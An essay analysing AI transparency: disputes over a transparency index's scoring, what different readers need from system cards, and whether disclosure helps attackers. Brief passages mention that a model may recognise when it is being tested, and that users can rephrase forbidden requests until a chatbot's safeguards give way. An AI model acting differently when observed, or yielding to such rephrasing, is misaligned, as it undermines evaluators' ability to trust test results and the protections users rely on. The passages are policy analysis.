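The critics counted one point out of 100 for releasing a model's weights and two for giving access to its training data. The index team replied that releasing weights helped a developer on six indicators, including those for a change log and a policy on retiring old versions. The critics then found that GPT-4 had earned five of those six points even though its weights were secret.

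The index team gave GPT-4 a transparency score of 48 and the critics gave it 0, though both knew the same facts, because they were measuring different things. The index team counted how many of 100 things OpenAI had disclosed about its model, product and policies. The critics assessed whether an outside researcher could learn how OpenAI had made the model. OpenAI could do moderately well by the first standard and fail completely by the second, so the scores don't contradict each other, and the gap between them doesn't show that transparency is subjective.

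The critics also rescored BLOOM-Z, a model from the international research collaboration BigScience, which had released the model's weights and data. They gave it 85, or 87 in the first version of their article, while no developer had scored above 54 in 2023. The critics disclosed that all of them had worked on the project or belonged to institutions involved in it, which gave them an interest in the result.

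Some of the critics' corrections concerned facts rather than values. For example, the index team had marked the project as not reporting who owned its computing hardware. The critics said this information was in the project's research paper, which its documentation linked to at the start. Anyone could check the paper to see which side was right.

Other corrections depended on how to interpret a rule. BLOOM-Z's licence restricted how people could use the model, but BLOOM-Z lost points for not specifying permitted users and behaviours. The critics thought the licence covered these, and by their count the team had wrongly withheld at least seven points over such matters. A clearer rule could settle such questions, though reasonable people might write it differently.

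The critics also identified more than ten questions that they thought made no sense for a model that anyone could download. For instance, the BigScience researchers could not say how many people their model affected, and could hardly have found out without spying on users. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* had already addressed this problem, stating that open developers can be fully transparent by being clear about how they do or do not monitor use. The index's team also told the critics that a developer could earn points by disclosing that it did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to disclaim every possible accusation. They seem right that a low score on such questions is poor evidence of secrecy, although a few sentences of disclaimer would have taken the project little effort.

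They are less convincing on risks. They compared a developer that writes at length about possible harms to a gun company that hands out pamphlets about firearm injuries, and said this made neither more transparent. This is fair for general warnings. But a gun company that published its own tests showing that one of its rifles misfires would surely be more transparent than one that kept such tests secret.

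Lambert reported that Shayne Longpre, one of the index's creators, had privately acknowledged flaws in the method and preferred an imperfect attempt to none. Several later changes answer the critics' complaints. The critics had objected that developers who rent computing power may not know how much energy they use. Since 2025, such a developer can earn the point by saying that it doesn't know and naming the supplier that has the figure. A test now counts as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and prompts. The team also reports how often its scorers disagreed and how far scores moved after companies replied, as the critics had wanted. Lambert was one of the outside reviewers of the new indicators, though this does not mean he endorsed the result.

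The team mostly kept its definition of transparency. Wan and colleagues treat openness, or public access to a model's weights, as separate from transparency. They also added indicators about companies as organisations, which moves the index further from the critics' idea of transparency and makes its purpose clearer. The weighting has barely changed. The 2025 list has one indicator each for open weights, outside access to the training data, and a description of the data detailed enough for others to replicate it.

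### Same answers, different ranking

An index that counts every question equally still gives more weight to topics with more questions. The critics complained that the original list covered common elements of machine-learning research anywhere from once to six or seven times.

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each answer 20 yes-or-no questions. Five are about how they built their models, and 15 are about their products and policies. Everyone agrees on all 40 answers.

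| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Points for building the model (out of 5) | 5 | 1 |
| Points for product and policies (out of 15) | 6 | 12 |
| Score if every question counts equally | 55% | 65% |
| Score if each group of questions counts for half | 70% | 50% |

If every question counts equally, Birch scores higher, with 13 points to Alder's 11. If each group counts for half, Alder scores higher, averaging 70% (from 100% and 40%) to Birch's 50% (from 20% and 80%).

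More generally, let *w* be the share of the weight given to questions about building the model. Alder scores 0.4 + 0.6*w*, and Birch scores 0.8 − 0.6*w*. They tie when *w* is one third. Counting every question equally sets *w* at one quarter, which is why Birch comes out ahead. More disclosure from Alder or Birch would not settle whether *w* should be above or below one third.

The real index contains similar cases. In 2025 Anthropic scored 46 and DeepSeek 32. But Anthropic earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model, while DeepSeek earned at least seven. A researcher interested only in that information would rank DeepSeek higher.

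Once someone has fixed the definition and the weights, the scoring is objective in the ordinary sense that anyone can check each answer against the documents. The ranking then follows by arithmetic. Scorers can still make mistakes, as the index team may have done with BLOOM-Z, but an answer can be mistaken only if there is a correct one.

Some comparisons do not depend on how the indicators are weighted. If one company earns every point that another earns, and a few more, no set of non-negative weights can rank it below the other. Anthropic and OpenAI come close to this. In 2025 they differed on 15 indicators, and Anthropic earned the point on 13 of them. OpenAI earned it on the other two, for its policy on deleting user data and its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI would rank higher only if those two indicators had more weight than the other 13 combined.

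EleutherAI's article argues that transparency is valuable as a means to other things, such as accountability. If so, some weights suit a particular purpose better than others, and choosing them is not just a matter of taste either. An index for researchers who want to reproduce a model should give a lot of weight to data and code, while one for job applicants who want to challenge a rejection should give very little to the number of chips.

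### Scores as targets

Companies that know the questions can tailor their disclosures to score well on them. The critics cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They predicted a "pay-to-win game" in which companies would hire staff to write about every item on the list, whether or not the results helped readers. Bommasani and colleagues had reported, as encouragement, that each of 82 indicators was already met by at least one developer. The critics thought this showed companies how to score 82 by copying others.

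IBM's score of 95 is a good test of this prediction. In 2025 the index team gave companies sample answers for the first time, and almost all of IBM's answers mirrored their format. IBM's score rose by 31 points. IBM appears to have written to the test, but much of what it wrote was informative. It estimated that its model had cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. It was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data, and one of two to state how much computing power it had used.

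The critics also expected the index to favour large, established companies that could afford the paperwork, but so far it has not. Two of the top three in 2025, Writer and AI21 Labs, were start-ups. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which have far more money to spend on documentation, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid very low scores but have little reason to seek high ones. The top three all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers do.

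Companies can also avoid a bad score by declining to take part. The team approached 23 companies in 2025, and ten of them, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, neither wrote a report nor received a score. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. Most companies that declined went unscored, but the team researched and scored six others that had not written reports.

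A more serious worry is that a company could earn points for false statements. The scorers checked whether a company had stated something, but for many items they could not check whether it was true. EleutherAI's article similarly argues that without access to weights and data, outsiders have to take a developer's word for many of its claims. IBM was the only company in the 2025 index to let outsiders such as auditors examine its training data, which by that standard may have been its most valuable disclosure.

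## Transparent to whom: what different readers need

The right weights for an index depend on its purpose, and the usefulness of a single document also depends on what it is for. A model card that helps an engineer choose between two models may not help a customer who wants to complain about one of them.

Audience-specific transparency is the degree to which a particular reader can use information for a particular purpose, with the time, skill and help she has. The claim "the model card is transparent" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reader and the purpose. Unlike Brännström and colleagues' definition, this one requires the reader to understand the information. It also requires the information to be true, because nobody can make a good decision with a false error rate, however clearly it is presented.

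It follows that adding true information can make a document less transparent to a reader if it buries the page she needs, and that a developer has to test a document on its intended readers. *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms* (Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues, 2021) outlines such a test, in which all participants would do the same tasks but only half would get an explanation of the model. Bell and colleagues complain that researchers usually invent a technique first and only then look for people it might help.

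### One diagnostic model, four readers

Suppose a company sells a program that reads chest X-rays and flags patients who may have lung cancer. It flags 90% of patients who have cancer and 10% of those who don't.

A patient whose scan the program has flagged wants to know how worried to be. Of 1,000 people at a screening clinic, perhaps ten have lung cancer. The program flags nine of them, along with 99 of the 990 people without it, so nine of the 108 flagged patients, or one in 12, have cancer. The program is 90% accurate, but a patient who reads that may conclude that her chance of having cancer is nine in ten. She also needs to know whether a doctor will look at the scan and what happens next, but a list of training datasets would not help her.

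A hospital buyer wants to know how well the program will work on the hospital's own patients. In a specialist clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients have cancer, the same program would flag 90 patients correctly and 90 wrongly, so half its flags would be right. The buyer can work this out only if the company publishes both error rates, and the answer is reliable only if the test patients resembled the hospital's. She would also want to know which X-ray machines the company used in its tests, and whether her radiologists have time to review 180 flagged scans per 1,000 patients.

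A regulator has to decide whether the evidence supports the company's claims for the system's intended use. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) says a safety certifier needs at least a technical specification and documents showing how the maker tested the system. Stricter levels may require source code, everything needed to repeat the tests, and details of the training data. How much to ask for depends on the danger, so a music recommender needs less documentation because its faults are unlikely to kill anyone.

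To check the two error rates herself, an auditor needs the scans, the confirmed diagnoses and the program's outputs. With these she could also calculate error rates for groups of patients the company did not report on. Much of this is confidential medical data, so a better-written card would not be a substitute for access to the records.

The regulator's file probably contains most of what the patient needs, but she would struggle to find it. The company could use the file to write her a one-page leaflet.

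### Sorting readers into groups

Pushkarna and colleagues sorted the people involved with a dataset into three groups. *Producers* create the dataset and its documentation. *Agents* read the documentation and can decide whether or how anyone uses the data; they include reviewers who never work with the data themselves. *Users* are people who use products that depend on the dataset. In the hospital example, the company's data team are producers, the buyer and the regulator are agents, and the patient is closest to a user.

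Dataset producers tended to imagine a single kind of reader, with deep technical knowledge and experience of similar datasets, but few readers fitted this description. The researchers also concluded that product users need quite different explanations, placed inside the product, so they restricted Data Cards to readers who could get technical help. A Data Card for the X-ray dataset, for example, would not be written for patients.

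To serve agents with different levels of skill, the researchers split each topic into questions at three levels of detail, which they named after optical instruments. Their example is sensitive information about people, such as race or age:

- **Telescope.** Does the dataset contain any such information?
- **Periscope.** Did the team collect each item on purpose, or could someone infer it from the rest of the data?
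- **Microscope.** Why did the team include it, and how might it affect the use of the dataset?

Telescope questions were the easiest to answer and the least useful. Microscope questions were the hardest, because teams had to put into words what they had never written down, but the answers helped readers assess risks. This is a weakness of layering, because a reader in a hurry will see the least useful layer first and may stop there.

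Readers also cared about what the producers did not know, and wanted to tell it apart from what the producers were withholding. A children's hospital would react differently to "we did not test the program on children" and "we do not disclose whether we tested it on children".

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers robots and AI systems rather than datasets. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes its definition of transparency as a transfer of information "from an autonomous system or its designers to a stakeholder". According to Winfield and his co-authors, who describe the draft standard, the definition also requires the information to be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form meaningful to the particular reader.

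The standard names five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each has its own scale, from 0 for no transparency up to 5. In abbreviated form, the draft's levels for robots looked like this for two of the groups:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explaining how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around an accident |
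| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | The robot can explain what it just did | The log follows a standard format and includes major decisions |
| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if…?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

You can't infer a system's level for one group from its level for another. A robot could keep a perfect log for investigators and have no user manual. Winfield and colleagues rate an imaginary teddy bear with cameras and a chatbot at level 2 for every group except the general public. It reaches only level 1 for the public, by announcing that it is a robot. A system needs only level 1 for a single group to comply with the standard, so they warn that calling it "compliant" without giving the separate ratings would be misleading.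 Separate ratings are better than one overall score, at least for readers who know which group they are in. The hospital buyer might not, because none of the five groups covers customers deciding whether to buy.

The levels mostly require that something exist, such as a manual or a log. An assessor can confirm this fairly easily, but readers may still not understand the manual. The drafters also found it hard to decide what to require when they could not foresee why a group would want transparency. That difficulty supports including a purpose in the definition.

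### A survey of 400 people

The best direct evidence on what different groups want is *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, a November 2026 paper by Smith, Chopra and colleagues. They surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders (who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers (who work on or advise on AI policy) between October 2025 and April 2026.

Respondents rated the importance of 13 features from 1 to 5 and said whether an AI tool they used provided each one. Six were things a user might see while using a chatbot, such as sources, confidence indicators and limits on what the system is for. The other seven concerned governance, such as independent audits, information about training data, and public documentation. To calculate what they called a gap, the researchers converted each feature's average importance to a scale from 0 to 100, then subtracted the percentage of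 people who said the feature was available. The gap is a rough measure because it subtracts a share of people from an average rating, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes its size hard to interpret.

End-users, builders and policymakers mostly wanted the same things. Accuracy and privacy were the top two concerns for all three groups when using AI tools. Every group also put protecting privacy among its top two goals for transparency. The other goal was safe and reliable systems for end-users and policymakers, and fairness for builders. One exception was knowing that AI had produced something, which was a priority for a third of policymakers but only 13–15% of the other groups.

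They differed much more over what they were getting:

| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Average importance of the features (0–100) | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Average availability | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Mean gap, according to the main text | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Mean gap, according to a figure note | 35.6 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
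| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Know of or have used model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |

The paper does not explain why it gives two sets of gaps, but the order of the groups is the same in both. Importance ratings barely vary between groups, so nearly all the difference comes from reported availability. Smith and colleagues see this as a sign of power, since builders have the most influence over which forms of transparency companies provide. That may be right, but builders may also know where to look. Privacy information is a possible example, as 80% of builders but only 66% of end-users said it was available. The two groups may also have had different products in mind.

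End-users who knew of system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 for builders. The two groups differed much more in awareness. For most end-users, the first problem with system cards seems to be that they have never heard of them, although the few who have heard of them are probably not typical.

The recruitment makes the comparison between groups less reliable. According to the main text, the researchers found builders mostly through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. But according to an appendix, they found both builders and policymakers mostly through their own professional contacts. This matters because an acquaintance of someone who studies AI transparency is more likely than most people to know what a model card is. About two-thirds of all respondents lived in the United States or South Africa, and about two-thirds were under 35.

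The availability figures also leave out everyone who answered "I don't know". Only 10 to 35 of the 400 people gave that answer for each user-facing feature, but 121 didn't know whether independent audits were available, and 97 didn't know whether documentation was. Suppose 30 people in 100 say a feature is available, 40 say it isn't and 30 don't know. Excluding the last group gives an availability of 43%, but only 30 of the 100 people know they have the feature. If transparency depends on what readers can use, people who don't know should be counted with those who lack the feature, and the true gaps for governance features are probably larger than the published ones.

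Smith and colleagues also tested whether people's priorities change with the situation. All participants first imagined asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is, and picked the three features that would help most. Only 12% of end-users picked usage limits, compared with 44% when the question was about the causes of a headache that had lasted four hours.

That is a large shift among the same people, but the wording may have caused some of it. For the north pole question, the usage limit was that the system was for educational study support and not for making final academic claims, which is nearly irrelevant to the question. For the headache question, it was advice to consult a medical professional and not to use the system for diagnosis. Even then, more end-users picked sources (74%) and an explanation (66%) than the usage limit. The result could still be useful to the designers of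 the X-ray program, because a patient may care a great deal about a limit that affects what she should do next, even if she doesn't care about limits in general.

### Whether longer system cards serve more readers

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The card for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, is just over 200 pages. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has roughly 40,000 words and would take an average reader nearly three hours. By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes the company's cards as "simple, structured overviews".

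The length of a card is a poor measure of its transparency. Anthropic cut its text by about a third from one card to the next, but few readers would call the company a third less transparent without knowing what it had cut. Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents regularly, wrote of the 319 pages that at some point "you have to say 'okay sure' and skip over various things". In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, on Don't Worry About the Vase, he suggests that confused readers ask Fable, Opus or Sol. The first two are Anthropic's own models, so a reader who does so may end up asking a model to explain its developer's account of it.

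Long cards do help specialists. Someone who studies how models resist misuse can go straight to the relevant section and find results that a summary would leave out. For other readers, the order of the material matters more than its length. Anthropic opens its card for Claude Opus 5 with an executive summary. OpenAI opens the Astra card with seven points about safety and also publishes them separately in its *Safety overview* (2026), which is about one-fortieth as long as the card. Even the overview would be hard for most hospital patients, because OpenAI mentions "checkpoint encryption" and a "Pareto improvement" without explaining either.

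A short card can also leave readers with more work to do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says the company's model cards are meant to provide "essential information", and the company hopes the details will help developers. The card for a later model, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for information about data processing, hardware and software. This avoids repetition, but buyers of 3.7 Flash have to read another model's card to find that information.

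Longer documents can also contain more mistakes. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected several charts that had labelled Fable as Mythos. OpenAI took 19 days to correct Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. Both companies listed the corrections at the front, which helps anyone who relied on the earlier version.

None of this reaches the 71% of end-users who did not know about system cards. BAIR's *Responsible AI Initiative*, guidance from AI researchers at Berkeley, recommends giving end-users information in the product itself, through citations and confidence signals, and keeping cards for people who build, deploy or oversee AI. Pushkarna and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about datasets.

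### What investors and others need from companies

Some readers care more about the company than about any one model. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published in July, covers what companies should say about AI in their financial and other public reports. It suggests how to apply existing reporting standards to AI and adds no new requirements. The recommendations address how a company governs AI, how AI affects its strategy, how it manages risks and impacts, and what it measures.

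The central idea is materiality, a concept from financial reporting. Information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main readers. This fits the relational definition, since materiality depends on a reader and a decision. The fact that nobody tested the X-ray program on children is material to a children's hospital but probably not to a clinic for the elderly. Partnership on AI also advises companies to leave out immaterial details, even where a reporting standard asks for them, because long disclosures can hide what matters. However, the company itself judges what is material, just as it judges what is "relevant" under the ISO/IEC definitions.

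A Partnership on AI annex rates how much six audiences use eight kinds of report. It rates model cards, system cards and incident reports as primary reading for regulators, business customers and developers, insurers, and safety researchers, but not for investors or for civil society groups and labour. Partnership on AI presents the ratings as a general analysis and cites no survey for them. The annex has no column for ordinary users such as patients, so it does not show which reports, if any, they should read.

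Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, similarly argue for starting with the reader's decision. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include it. They think an AI system's benchmark results are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. This is in tension with the annex, which makes regulators primary readers of the cards that contain those results, and with the survey, in which 70% of policymakers knew of model cards.

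### Objections to writing for separate audiences

**People with the same job may want different things from transparency.** Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who built systems of several cooperating AI agents. Some wanted transparency to expose the inner workings so that developers could find bugs. Others wanted it to show users what a system could not do. The same person's needs also change with the task. In Smith and colleagues' survey, 56% of builders put at least one governance feature in their top three when they imagined asking a chatbot a factual question, and 77% did when they imagined choosing a model for a product.

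This is a good objection to sorting readers by job title, but not to the relational definition, which already includes a purpose. A company could organise its documents around decisions, such as whether to buy the program or whether to ask for a second opinion, and let anyone read any of them, since some patients are also statisticians. It will not foresee every decision, as work on the IEEE standard showed, so it should also let readers move on to more detail.

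Tailoring disclosure to different readers can give companies an excuse to tell the public less. A company that wants to hide a poor test result could decide that patients don't need it, and patients would have trouble objecting because they wouldn't know what was missing. The public may also care about more than the answer on the screen. In a focus group that Smith and colleagues held with end-users, participants asked where their data was going and who was accountable for it.

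The best reply is that a company can choose what a reader sees first without limiting what she can see. It can give patients a one-page leaflet that links to the full published test results, which a patient can then show to her doctor. Smith and colleagues warn against using their findings to justify reduced disclosure, and want companies to also present the same information in more accessible forms. Laws can also set a minimum level of disclosure for each audience. If a company wants to withhold something from the public altogether, it should have to give a better reason, such as a specific danger, than that most people would not understand it.

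Documents written for different readers may contradict one another, or only seem to. For example, a leaflet for screening patients might put the chance that a flagged patient has cancer at one in 12, while a brochure for specialist clinics puts it at one in two. Both figures follow from the same error rates, because cancer is more common among patients at specialist clinics, but a patient who saw both could reasonably suspect that one was wrong. Each document should therefore state which patients its figure applies to.

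Real inconsistencies are harder to prevent. Lucic and colleagues suggest producing different explanations from the same underlying information. In their example, one method calculates how much each factor influenced a model's predictions. A user gets a simple ranking of the factors, and an engineer gets detailed plots of the same numbers. This works well for numbers, but someone still has to choose the words and caveats for each reader, and those can become inconsistent.

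OpenAI published two versions of the Astra overview, one inside the system card and one on a separate page. Both report that the model did better than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The system card version then refers readers to a section on what the tests can and cannot show, including the problem that a model may recognise when it is being tested. The separate page lacks that sentence, perhaps because OpenAI revised the card after publication and not the page. The versions don't contradict each other, but people who read only the separate page, who are also the least likely to check, get a slightly rosier picture.

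## The argument that disclosure helps adversaries

One reason to withhold information from the public is that adversaries could use it. Procope and colleagues at Meta warned that information about how a system works could lead to adversarial attacks, in which someone designs inputs to make a model fail. They also warned that malicious people might use a system card to reverse-engineer the system.

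The warning is plausible, but it is not yet an argument for withholding anything. That argument needs four premises:

1. Adversaries would learn something from the document that they don't already know.
2. This would make their attempts cheaper or more likely to succeed.
3. They could not learn it as cheaply in some other way.
4. The added harm would exceed what defenders, users and the public would gain from the document.

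Procope and colleagues discussed the problem in a single paragraph, which covered what adversaries might learn and how they might use it, but not whether they could find it out anyway. To balance transparency and security, they suggested giving different stakeholders different levels of information, but did not specify which information would be too dangerous to publish. Most useful information, such as a street map, also helps a few criminals, so an argument against disclosure has to compare the harm with the benefit. It also has to address particular pieces of information, because one dangerous paragraph in a 200-page system card is a reason to remove only that paragraph.

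The premises about usefulness and alternatives are hard to satisfy with the same adversary. An expert can use almost anything a developer discloses but could have worked out much of it alone, while a beginner needs the disclosure but may not be able to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) conclude in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two. Who falls in that zone depends on what the developer publishes. Code is most useful to people who could not have written it, and model weights are most useful to people who could not have paid for the training.

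Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the popular excuse for publishing that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make.

### Security, copying, privacy and lawsuits

Warnings about disclosure often combine several harms. In one sentence, Partnership on AI mentions loss of privacy, malicious copying or abuse, and competitive disadvantage for ethically minded developers. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) adds legal and reputational harm, because readers may treat a documented risk as a sign of negligence. Any of these harms could justify withholding something, but they affect different parties and have different remedies.

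A security harm occurs when someone gets past a system's safeguards or makes the system malfunction. The victims are often users or bystanders. The obvious remedy is to fix the weakness before describing it.

Copying by a competitor mainly hurts the developer, and customers may gain from lower prices. It becomes a security problem if the copy lacks the original's safeguards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, sensibly suggests that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know. The report favours disclosure, which is unsurprising because Bommasani also led the first transparency index.

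Privacy is a separate reason to withhold data, and it applies even if nobody ever attacks the system. Partnership on AI gives the example of a medical image dataset, whose publication would violate the patients' privacy. The developer could still publish the number of patients, their ages and the hospitals that treated them, which is most of what a buyer needs.

Avoiding legal liability is the least attractive reason for secrecy, since people injured by a product may deserve to know what the company knew. Based on the history of tobacco litigation, Bommasani and colleagues expect that publishing safety information and having outsiders verify it would protect careful developers from lawsuits and leave careless ones exposed. This may be too optimistic, because a careful developer that documents 50 risks could reasonably fear that a jury will treat each one as an admission.

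The legal scholar Peter Swire distinguished a "security motive" for secrecy from a "competitive motive". According to *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of one of his articles, he considered the two largely independent. A company might hide a training method from competitors even though attackers couldn't use it, or publish an interface to attract customers even though attackers will study it. When a company cites both motives, outsiders can't tell whether either alone would have been enough.

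### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

The best-known example of this argument is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), which cites "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as reasons for withholding details of the model's design, hardware, data and training. It does not explain which of these details would be dangerous to publish, or how.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was competition, and that the company did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly. He said safety would become a more important reason as models became more capable.

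The four premises help to separate the two reasons. A criminal who wanted GPT-4's help with a scam would have gained very little from knowing how many chips OpenAI had used, but a rival laboratory would have gained more. That could still be a safety concern if a less careful rival used the information to build an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This argument is coherent, but it depends on the rival being unable to work out the method otherwise, and OpenAI offered no evidence about that.

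The material OpenAI did publish also fits Sutskever's account. The same report came with a long system card on risks such as disinformation and cyberattacks and on the company's measures against them. OpenAI therefore disclosed much more about how people might misuse the model than about how to build it. We would expect roughly this from a company worried mainly about rivals, although it could also mean that OpenAI judged the risk descriptions too general to help anyone.

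OpenAI said it planned to show further technical details to outside parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. In doing so, the company at least recognised that it was not the ideal judge of its own reasons.

### Secrecy that works once

The usual reply to the argument that disclosure helps adversaries comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured the whole system except the key. A key is short and an army can change it quickly, but replacing an entire cipher is slow and expensive, so it makes sense to depend on the secret that is easier to replace. Engineers use the term "security through obscurity" for relying on an attacker's ignorance of the design.

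Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if its design becomes public. The principle allows secrets, such as the key, and a company could follow it without publishing anything.

The principle is also hard to apply to AI, because many safeguards have nothing like a key. A chatbot's refusals come from its training, and no short secret number separates the requests it refuses from those it answers. Kerckhoffs would have said that a safeguard was badly designed if it worked only while attackers didn't know about it, but a developer may have nothing better. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, similarly argues that hiding would become more important again if mathematicians broke today's main ciphers and no strong replacement existed. Early in the twentieth century, the best codebreakers could fairly easily read other countries' diplomatic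 messages.

Swire asked why computer experts say there is "no security through obscurity" while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. He compares secrecy to a pit hidden under leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in, but anyone who survives or sees it happen will avoid the pit next time and may tell others where it is. Secrecy is therefore less useful when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Attacking a walled city is expensive and dangerous, but a hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times from home. In 2001, the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers.

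A public chatbot is much more like the firewall than the city, because anyone with an account can rephrase a forbidden request a hundred times and post the version that works. The premise that adversaries could not learn something as easily in another way is therefore often false.

Swire also describes when secrecy keeps working. A defender can fill in old pits and dig new ones at random, so that every attack is like a first attack. An AI company can similarly change its filters without notice. Hidden cameras differ from pits because an intruder may never discover them. Likewise, a program that silently flags suspicious accounts for human review gives an attacker much less to learn from than one that immediately blocks a message.

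In 2004 Swire turned these ideas into a more general model. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of the article, explains that it sorts cases by how much disclosure helps each side:

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military | Information sharing |

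The two slogans belong to different cells. Publishing a minefield's position helps the enemy without telling the army anything new. Publishing the code of widely used software can alert thousands of people who need to protect themselves. The hard cases are in the "information sharing" cell, where disclosure greatly helps both attackers and defenders. A new way to get past the safeguards of several chatbots would probably belong there.

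### When openness helps both sides equally

Openness can help attackers and defenders equally. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson derived this from a standard model of how software becomes more reliable.

People who test a program and fix its flaws tend to find the most obvious ones first. After *t* hours of testing, the chance of finding another flaw in the next hour is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with, so ten times as much testing makes the program about ten times as reliable.

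Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw five times harder to find. Then 10,000 hours of testing finds only as many flaws as 2,000 hours would with the code visible, so more flaws remain. An attacker who could see the code would find flaws at a rate of *K*/2,000 per hour. But the attacker can't see it either and works five times more slowly, so the actual rate is *K*/(5 × 2,000), or *K*/10,000, the same as if testers and attackers had been able to see the code from the start.

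The theorem holds only if there are many independent flaws, people find them at random, and someone fixes each one immediately. Anderson did not think the real world met these conditions. He used the theorem to show where to look for reasons that openness or secrecy might be better in a particular case.

If a company does most of the useful testing itself, with full access to a system that outsiders cannot inspect, secrecy gives it an advantage by slowing attackers much more than testers. Anderson doubted that this would matter for popular software, because tens of thousands of outside testers would soon do far more work than a few dozen insiders. It might matter more for an AI company with expert staff, automated tests, and users who rarely report what they find.

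Attackers also need to find only one flaw. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours on average to find. An attacker would need about 1,000 hours to find one of them, but a defender who spent a million hours would have only about one chance in a thousand of finding that same flaw first. Anderson cites Eric Rescorla's conclusion that disclosing and fixing such flaws could do more harm than good, because each fix makes the system hardly any safer, while anyone who has not installed it becomes an easy target. Language models may be in a similar position if countless phrasings get past their safeguards.

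Fixes also take time. IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them, according to a 1984 study that Anderson cites. Customers delay installing updates because an update can break something important. When Anderson wrote, most network attacks used flaws that already had a fix.

But secrecy can make companies even slower to fix flaws. Anderson and his colleagues warned a vendor about a flaw before publishing it, and the vendor spent the entire grace period arguing about which department was to blame. In another case, vendors told customers the published attacks were "not important", and the customers did nothing. Anderson thought little might get done without the threat of eventual publication.

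### Why AI may differ from software

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Many critics replied with arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that withholding the original was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought these critics were generalising from software security, a field unusually favourable to disclosure. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, the fix removes it completely, and computers can install the fix automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from the key to a single room. He said the only simple and fully effective remedy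 was to replace the locks with ones that had no master key.

Many harmful uses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone and obtain money. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up and can't be changed quickly. Software that detects synthetic voices might help, but companies would have to monitor calls, and attackers could train their synthetic voices to evade detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security on balance in a "significant fraction of cases", more often than in computer security.

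Their argument is about research that gives people new abilities, and it applies less well to documents about a particular product. If a bank's system card reveals that its fraud detector misses fraudulent payments below $50, the bank can change the detector. They also left out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, and described their analysis as only one part of deciding whether to publish.

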